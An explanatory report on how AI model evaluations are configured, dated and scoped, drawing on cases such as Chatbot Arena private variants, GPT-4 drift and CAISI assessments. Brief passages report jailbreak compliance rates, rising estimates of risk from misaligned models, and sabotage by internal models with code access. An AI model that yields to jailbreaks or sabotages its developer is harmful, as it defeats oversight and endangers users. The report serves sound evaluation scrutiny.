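Access to tools can affect a score more than the effort setting does. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% with a cropping tool and the ability to run code, and 42.6% without them. On GDP.pdf, which tests work with long professional documents, it scored about the same without tools (85.4%) as with them (85.1%). The older Fable 5 rose from 82.7% without tools to 87.1% with them on the same test. Fable 5.1 therefore led only when neither model had tools, though the margins in both conditions were small enough that they could be due to chance.

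Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its task, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. It can help a model by prompting it to keep trying, or hurt it by presenting the material badly. On OfficeQA Pro, a test that uses old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when the data company Databricks supplied them as images. Anthropic attributes most such differences to the format. But it tested Mythos 5 without production safeguards, so the nine-point gap can't be attributed to the format alone.

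A language model generates text one piece at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Sampling settings determine how the software chooses among them. When the temperature setting is low, it nearly always picks the most likely piece, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely pieces more often. Changing the temperature can raise or lower a model's score. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that the ranking of the best models in mathematical reasoning changed with the sampling settings, random seeds, prompt format and hardware.

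Because sampling is random, evaluators also need to state how many attempts they made and how they combined the results. Fable 5.1 attempted each Toolathlon task three times. It succeeded in 77.8% of the attempts, solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once, and solved 73.1% of them every time. A report could present any of these figures as the model's headline score.

### Nine downgrades on SWE-bench Verified

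The effects of weak settings can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% with maximum reasoning. They apply nine downgrades typical of what published papers leave out. Each reduces the score to a fraction of its previous value, and all nine together reduce it to 9.9%, about 0.123 of the original score.

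| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Score after it | Basis | Model change in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 72.7% | Measured | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Tier | 0.88 | 64.0% | Measured | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffolding | 0.53 | 33.9% | Measured | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | 23.4% | Interpolated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |
| Five others combined | about 0.42 | 9.9% | Interpolated | None stated |

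The value for the last five is the total, 0.123, divided by the product of the first four fractions, 0.29, which gives about 0.42. "Measured" means both scores in the comparison come from SWE-bench Verified itself. For the interpolated steps, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the effect from the nearest public experiments they could find.

None of the nine fractions isolates the effect of one setting. All three measured steps change the model as well as the setting, and so does the step for tools. By the fourth step, the model has changed from Opus 4.6 to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier. Much of the fall to 23.4% may therefore reflect older models, and the further fall below 23.4% depends on estimates.

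Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the settings act independently. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the settings interact in practice and can compensate for one another. For example, a model that reasons for longer may need less help from its scaffolding. Gringras and Salahshoor present the 9.9% as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Opus 4.6's score under poor conditions.

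Their more general arithmetic doesn't depend on these particular values. If nine settings each kept 95% of a score, 63% of it would remain, and if each kept 90%, only 39% would remain. Small omissions can compound, but the size of the effect has to be measured on the task in question. In the clean comparisons, Fable 5.1 without tools kept 49% of its score on Chartography and all of it on GDP.pdf, so readers can't apply a standard correction to a paper that left tools out.

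### Testing what an endpoint serves

Any company with the hardware can offer an open-weights model through an API, and several may sell different versions of it under the same name. A company can quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. It can also fine-tune the model or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that makes the text identifiable later. Heavy quantization tends to lower scores, while fine-tuning can raise or lower them.

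Evaluators can check for such changes without seeing the company's computers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe how in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They treat the question as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution:

1. Run the published weights on your own machine, give them a fixed set of prompts, and collect several answers to each. These are the reference samples.
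2. Send the same prompts to the company's endpoint, with the same sampling settings, and collect its answers.
3. Measure how alike the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Work out how large a difference chance alone would produce, and conclude that the endpoint serves something different if the observed one is larger than that.

The measure in the third step is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. Gao and colleagues found that a simple similarity rule, which counts the positions where two answers match, worked well.

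Suppose the reference weights complete a sentence with "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time, while the endpoint gives "blue" 40% and "grey" 60%. Count two answers as similar only if they are identical. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.58, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.46. The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero, apart from sampling noise. One way to estimate the noise is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and see how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones did.

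Gao and colleagues tried candidate tests on a million completions from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions. With an average of only 10 samples per prompt, the string-matching test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of the 31 would have failed by chance, so most of these differences were probably real.

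A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. Passing does not rule out a change, because at that power the test misses nearly a quarter of real changes. The method also needs a trustworthy reference, which nobody outside the developer has for a closed model, so the best available substitute is the developer's own API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used that substitute to study shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. The study applied Model Equality Testing to three of these services, covering eight model configurations and four benchmarks. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed detectably from OpenAI's on a mathematics test and a science test. Evidence from LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from the way it responds, was consistent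 with this finding. The paper warns that passing Model Equality Testing doesn't certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

An evaluator who uses a reseller should therefore name the reseller, and shouldn't assume that the model name on the invoice is correct. For open-weight models, it is safest for evaluators to run the weights themselves and report the precision. If that is too expensive, they can test the endpoint with a few hundred prompts on the same days as the evaluation, because the provider could change what it serves soon afterwards.

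## Dating the test

A provider can change the system it serves from one day to the next, so evaluators need to report when they ran a test. If they don't, readers usually use the publication date, which may be months after the test and is a poor guide to what was tested.

If the evaluators used an alias such as chat-latest, the test dates show which snapshot they reached. Readers can also check the dates against the provider's record of service faults and see which other models the evaluators could have included. For example, a paper published in December 2026 may call a model the best available based on tests run in mid-September. Those tests couldn't have included GPT-6 Sol, which came out on September 22, or its successor GPT-6.2 Sol, whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of November 17.

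### Five dates that readers confuse

Suppose evaluators had early access to Model A and tested a checkpoint before its release. Their result would have at least five dates.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Developer freezes the tested version | February 9 | The result doesn't cover any later training |
| First run | February 12 | Faults that ended earlier can't have affected the score |
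| Last run | February 20 | Faults that began later can't have affected it either |
| Developer releases the model | March 2 | The public version may differ from the tested one |
| Evaluators publish | April 14 | Newer models may have come out since the last run |

People can test a snapshot for as long as the provider offers it, so the date in its identifier doesn't show when a test was run. Providers may also revise a report after its publication date. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised the card for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, and added results on updated versions of some alignment tests. Anyone who quotes the card therefore needs to say which edition they read.

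### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered at the same time in its API. In the best-known test, they asked whether a given number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 questions right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

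All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases, all four versions listed the possible factors and then gave an answer without doing the divisions.

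Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that the study did not show a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, which costs too much to repeat, while developers regularly adjust its behavior with cheaper fine-tuning. They had a similar objection to the coding test, which checked whether an answer would run unedited. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding text around its code, and the test counted that as a failure.

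In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the enlarged test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The details of GPT-4's fall mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, though it still looks like a serious loss. The June version classified about 99% of the numbers as composite. It was right about 499 of the 500 composites and only 12 of the 500 primes, for an overall accuracy of 51.1%. The March score needn't reflect much arithmetic either. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. A model that classified those as composite and everything else as prime would have scored about 84%, almost exactly GPT-4's March score. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but its score is no evidence that it did anything harder. One of its March answers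 included the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3 (3 × 1,441 = 4,323).

The results of a second mathematics test are harder to explain by a switch from "yes" to "no". Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between March and June, probably because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 10 characters, compared with more than 2,000 in March. This too may have been a change in behavior rather than ability, but anyone who relied on that prompt would have got much worse answers.

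Both sides agreed that two versions of GPT-4 from the same year could give opposite answers to the same question, so a 2023 report on "GPT-4" that gives neither the snapshot nor the test dates is of little use for tasks like these. The argument that updates change behavior but not ability is also weaker now, because developers do much more training after pretraining than they did then, and some of it is meant to add abilities.

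### Updates under an unchanged name

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT's ordinary chat but kept the previous versions in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. The names didn't change, so the system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the versions "July" and "August". Two people who used GPT-5.6 Sol on August 7 could have been using different models, one in chat and the other in Codex. To identify the version, a reader would need to know the interface as well as the date.

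The card also shows how much a score can change under one name. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about gore, the original GPT-5.5 Instant avoided disallowed output 60.4% of the time, the May update 79.7% and the June update 82.7%. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those it published at launch, so anyone who copies one into a new table should copy its date too.

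OpenAI did much the same with the next generation. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). A week later, it released an upgraded Sol under a new number, GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI, 2026). On October 7, it updated the two September models without renumbering them and published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The card has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and deception. Its title identifies the versions only as the "October 2026 update".

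The version numbers no longer follow the order of release, since the October version of GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-6.1 Sol. The alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot on October 7, as it had on the day of the August update, so the October update was probably also meant for chat. If so, a mid-October score for "GPT-6 Sol" could belong to either the September or the October version, and readers would need the snapshot or the interface to tell which.

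Naming versions by month works only if a model is updated no more than once a month. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna, dated October 29, so "GPT-6 Luna (October)" could mean either of two versions. Full dates avoid the problem. In 2025, OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant and identified both by day.

### When outside evaluators had access

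Outside evaluators often have to test when the developer gives them access. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, covers the version that OpenAI released in July. About six weeks after the report, ChatGPT's paying users got an August version under the same name. OpenAI found the two versions similar on several intelligence tests, so METR's results may still hold for the August version, but METR's report can't establish that.

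METR published its observations on the early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, when they were already 47 days old. A reader who saw only that date would probably assume that METR had tested the finished model.

The length of access also matters. METR, for example, had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5. Finding no dangerous behavior in two weeks is weaker evidence than finding none in three months, and readers can take this into account only if the report gives the access dates. The report needs run dates as well, because an evaluator with two weeks of access may have made every run on the last two days.

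### Three faults in Claude's service

Faults in the infrastructure that serves a model can affect a test even when it uses a pinned snapshot. In August and September 2025, three such faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates and, for one of the faults, the share of requests affected.

| Fault | Models and dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
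|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Stray foreign characters or obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25–September 2 | Not given |
| Software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, from late August to September 4; probably Opus 3, to September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

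The first fault became much more common after August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The faults had little effect on customers who reached Claude through other companies. On Amazon's service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms.

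Suppose an evaluator had sent Sonnet 4 a 200-question test during the worst hour. If the model normally got 62% right, and half that on misrouted requests, its expected score would have been 57%. The halving is illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were. The margin of error on 200 questions is about seven points, so the evaluator would have had no reason to suspect a fault. But the result could have put Sonnet 4 behind a rival that normally scores 60%. If the evaluator had repeated the test in October and got 62%, the model would have seemed to improve, although its weights were the same.

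Long tasks could have been affected more, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An agent might have done nearly a whole task on the wrong servers.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company explains that it relied too heavily on noisy tests and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 12 that Anthropic had found the causes, and added a link to the full account on September 17. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 on August 31 would have waited more than two weeks for an explanation.

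OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 25, 2026. If a report on image tests of either model gives only "September 2026" as its test date, readers can't tell whether the runs came before or after the fix.

### A dating procedure

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems with four steps, none of which costs much compared with the test itself.

1. **Pin a snapshot.** Use a dated identifier where there is one. For an alias or an app, note the version on both the first and last days, in case it changed in between. If nobody can establish the version, *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* recommends claiming less: the evaluators can report what they observed on a given date, but shouldn't attribute a later difference to an update.

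2. **Log the time of every run.** If the provider later discloses a fault, the evaluators can then find the affected runs and repeat only those. It is worth checking the provider's status page again just before publication, since the explanation may come weeks after the fault.

3. **Repeat a fixed set of probes at the start and end of the window.** These are questions the evaluators never change, and the set should have a balance of right answers, so that a model that merely switches from "yes" to "no" doesn't seem to have lost an ability. Evaluators should keep the full answers and count how many changed, as well as how many were right.

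4. **State what would trigger a retest.** *Version Drift* suggests retesting mainly when something changes, such as the snapshot behind an alias, the system prompt, the scoring or the provider, because a monthly rerun can become paperwork. How much to retest depends on what people are using the result to decide.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 probes right on the first day and 33 on the last, with eight answers going from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The evaluators should look for a cause before combining the week's results. Running the probes twice on the same day shows how many answers change by chance.

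Probes often miss rare or brief faults. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, 50 probes have only a one-in-three chance of including a faulty one. Probes on Monday and Friday can't reveal a fault that lasts from Tuesday to Wednesday, so evaluators need the log too.

For the test of Model A's released snapshot, the dating lines might read:

- **Version:** model-a-2026-03-02, pinned for every run.
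- **First and last run:** March 9, 2026, 09:10 UTC; March 13, 2026, 16:45 UTC. The published log gives the time of each request.
- **Probes:** 50 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". The model got 40 right on March 9 and 39 on March 13, and five answers changed.
- **Service faults:** none reported for those dates when last checked, on April 10.
- **Published:** April 14, 2026.
- **Retest if:** the developer replaces this snapshot in its products or discloses a fault between March 9 and 13.

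## Accounting for related models that were left out

A report can name the snapshot, describe its configuration and date every run without mentioning the most closely related models. Readers then make their own assumptions about those models, depending on what the report leaves out. The table uses the hazard test on which Model A scored 62%.

| Model left out | What readers are likely to assume | A sentence that would correct it |
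|---|---|---|
| Another tier | Model A mini and Model A Pro score about the same | "We tested only the standard tier; the others may score higher or lower." |
| Higher-compute mode | 62% is the most a paying customer could get | "We did not test the mode that spends more computation on each answer, which may score higher." |
| Fine-tune | A customized version refuses whatever the original refuses | "Customers can fine-tune this model, and we did not test whether it still refuses afterward." |
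| Helpful-only variant | The model didn't know the answers it didn't give | "We had no version without refusal training, so some of the 76 failures may be refusals." |
| Unreleased internal model | Model A is the developer's strongest model | "The developer told us on March 9 that its staff were using a stronger model." |
| Private candidate | The developer tried only one version | "The developer ran 12 versions on this test and released the one with the highest score." |
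| Rival's current model | "Best" means best on the day of publication | "We chose the comparison models on March 1; Model B came out on April 2." |

Most of these assumptions understate the risk, because the missing model is usually stronger or less restricted than the tested one. Smaller tiers are an exception, but they are not necessarily safer. A mini model probably knows less about dangerous biology, but it may refuse less reliably.

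### Why the reason matters

Suppose the evaluators skipped Model A Pro because they couldn't afford to run it. They decided this before seeing any scores, so Pro's absence from the results doesn't reflect how it would have done. Pro would still probably have scored higher, because expensive models tend to be better.

If a report leaves out a model because it came out after the last run, anyone can check that reason. In the first week of September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Each company would have struggled to include the others' new models in its own tables. Readers can't easily make the comparison afterward either. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) reviewed 22 model and system cards and found that two releases can each have long benchmark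 tables but share little head-to-head evidence.

Lack of access is harder to interpret because it matters who was responsible. An outside evaluator may have asked too late, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result has a motive to refuse, so "the developer declined our request" is more informative than "we had no access".

Evaluators sometimes leave a model out because they judge it equivalent to the one they tested. Unlike citing a tight budget, this makes a claim about the omitted model, so they need evidence to show that the tested model's results are a good enough guide to it.

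If a developer keeps a model confidential by not mentioning it at all, readers can't tell that anything is missing. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic told readers that it had redacted some text. It did so either because the text could help people misuse the model or because it was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit.

A poor result is the only one of these reasons that depends on the score. If a developer tests five versions and drops the four that did worst, the published score will tend to be too high, even if the developer ran every test properly. On a hazard test, the developer may instead be tempted to drop the versions that scored highest. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the developer tested.

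### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of the time.

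Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the operators let a few companies test several versions anonymously and publish a score only for the one they preferred. To count these private variants, they collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

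Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. They simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score among up to 50 of them. The best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants.

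They also ran two experiments on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. They then compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

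The gap between the two copies must be due to chance. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error was about 11 points, and chance alone would make two such scores differ by about 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is a little over twice its standard error, so one of them was probably better, though chance may have exaggerated the difference.

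Private variants also give a developer more user prompts to train on. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the operators permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time.

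The operators disputed much of the paper when it came out. They said that submitting more variants than a competitor is not unfair to the competitor, and that they publish scores only for models that providers release. They also called the simulation flawed, likening it to a claim that the best three-point shooter in the NBA is overrated because he comes from the same league as everyone else.

### How much selection adds

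The basketball analogy works only if the chosen variant is better than the others and didn't just score higher by luck. Luck can add a lot to the top score when there are many variants to choose from.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The largest of the 27 errors is, on average, about two standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 11 points, the highest-scoring variant would on average score about 22 points above its true value. With three variants, the average excess would be 0.85 standard errors, or about 9 points.

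Correlation between the errors reduces the effect. Each error then has a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't help anyone pick a winner. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then for 27 variants:

average excess ≈ 2 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The excess falls to 1.4 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5, to 1 at 0.75, and to about 0.6 at 0.9. The correlation may be high on a fixed benchmark, because every variant answers the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores. On Chatbot Arena the variants get different prompts and different voters, so their errors are probably closer to independent.

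Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the family's average. On average, half of that lead is a real difference in quality, which the operators' analogy describes, and half is luck, which is what the complaint about selection is about.

If a provider privately tests several variants and releases whichever scored best, luck biases that score upward, even if scores are published only for released models. The operators could remove this bias by discarding the votes cast during private testing and starting the count again at release. If they kept the old votes, the bias would shrink as new ones came in.

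### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. The experimental version's label included the date March 26, so it may have been one of the 27 private variants from that month.

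The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters, and they updated their policies. When they added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd, 30 places below the experimental one. Luck could account for a few of those places, but a gap that large suggests the two versions really differed.

Singh and colleagues cite the episode when they warn that a leaderboard model may not match the one the public can use. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but most people remembered the name and the rank. Meta could have prevented the confusion by adding "We are not releasing this version, and we have no Arena score for the one we are releasing."

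### The US government's evaluations of Chinese models

Governments also have to decide which models to include. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated a series of Chinese models. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

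On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI said in its announcement that the president's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, but it did not explain why it had chosen these versions or these American models.

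DeepSeek and Anthropic both had newer models than the ones CAISI tested. DeepSeek had released V3.1-Terminus on September 22 and V3.2-Exp on September 29, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. CAISI could hardly have tested models that were one day old, and including the newer models might not have changed its main finding, since the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1.

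The finding on cost was less secure. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance. But DeepSeek had cut its API prices by more than half when it launched V3.2-Exp the day before. If the cost per task also halved, V3.2-Exp would be cheaper than the American model, at about $50 compared with $65 for work that cost $100 on V3.1. If the report had named the newer version, readers would have known to check.

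The findings also differ among the three DeepSeek models. V3.1 was the most capable, while R1-0528 was the most secure. Even R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from the tests of seven models, saying they showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

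CAISI wrote more about scope in its 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers a model whose weights Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI dated the assessment July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. One stated aim was to compare GLM-5.2 with "historical frontier AI models" from both countries. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers at reduced precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and warned that results through Z.ai's API might differ.

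CAISI also stated that it had not tested versions with their safeguards removed. It added that anyone who runs open weights can get around the safeguards, so its misuse results were a lower bound. Leaving these versions out probably made little difference to the exploit-development results, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the 10 tasks. But GLM-5.2 sometimes refused sensitive biology questions, and a version without safeguards could have answered more of them.

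CAISI was less clear about rivals. Its table of capability results compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table leaves out Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched a week before GLM-5.2 came out, and CAISI doesn't explain the omission in its scope section. The reason may be that Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12 to July 1. *Model Cards*, Free Systems' index of releases, shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 also came out in July.

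Kimi K3 appeared the day before NIST released the assessment. CAISI's wording allowed for this, since it called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly limited its claim about GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the "time of testing". Later releases don't make either statement false. Z.ai itself launched GLM-5.3 four weeks after the assessment came out, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and NIST has since listed a publication on that model.

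*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026, says the two institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. But the text doesn't name the American comparison models, describing them only as the "most cyber-capable" ones. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark. Comparing Kimi K3 with the older figure would overstate its lead by more than two points.

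A report can leave out tests as well as models. In 2025, CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick in August to ask about CAISI's failure to keep publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The choice of comparison models also affects estimates of how far behind China is. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier of publicly released models. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking. All these figures are based on models that outsiders could test. If an American company was using something better internally, its lead over Z.ai was longer than the gap between their released models.

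### Stronger models inside the developer

A developer's card for a released model needn't mention stronger models the company has trained. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover more than its products, and the August 2026 edition includes an unreleased model called Model 2. This model is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

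The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that Anthropic published the report on August 14 and that it covers the period up to July 15. If Model 2 dates from that period, Anthropic had a stronger model within about five weeks of launching Mythos 5. Someone who read only the Mythos 5 card that summer would probably have thought Mythos 5 was the company's best model.

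Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that the model was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests without intending to release them. The model still matters for safety because Anthropic's staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model with access to a developer's own code could do harm there even if customers never use it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so attributing the change to Model 2 would require further evidence.

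Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the "relevant AI model(s)" in its analysis of sabotage. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 "or less capable Anthropic models", in the words of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This argument covers many models without testing each one, but it assumes that capability can be ranked on a single scale. Anthropic's own snapshots of Opus 4.6 couldn't be ranked this way, since some did better on biology and others on hacking. The argument also doesn't cover any stronger model Anthropic had at the time.

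Outsiders can't confirm that a developer has disclosed every such model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading the August edition, but only on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A developer could make omissions easier to check for by stating in every card whether its staff were using a more capable model when the card was published, and whether it had run the same hazard tests on that model. It could do this without naming the model or describing how it works. An outside evaluator would have to attribute the answer to the developer, or report that the developer declined to give one.

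## When results for one model can stand in for another

Developers release more model versions and modes than they fully test. For the rest, they rely on *stand-in claims*, arguing that results for a tested model are good enough evidence about an untested one. Such a claim can be sound, but readers can check it only if the developer explains what the two models share, how they differ, why the differences shouldn't matter for the risk in question, and how much margin remains below the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards.

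### The parts of the argument

As with o1, some results in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* come from a near-final checkpoint. Red teamers and two persuasion studies used that checkpoint, and OpenAI ran all other evaluations on the released model. The two versions had the same base model and differed by "small incremental post training improvements", so OpenAI judged that the earlier findings still held. The card describes what the versions share and roughly how they differ, but it doesn't explain why the extra training wouldn't make the model more persuasive, or report how close the earlier results had come to a worrying level.

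The reason for applying one model's results to another has to fit the particular risk. For the GPT-5 models, it would have been reasonable to treat the larger model's results as an upper limit on the smaller one's factual knowledge, but not on its hacking ability. When OpenAI tested them on five simulated networks that a model has to break into, gpt-5-thinking couldn't solve any without hints, while the mini version solved one of them twice in 30 trials. With hints, the mini version was also the first model to solve a harder one. OpenAI thought the mini version did better probably because the larger model typically stopped working sooner.

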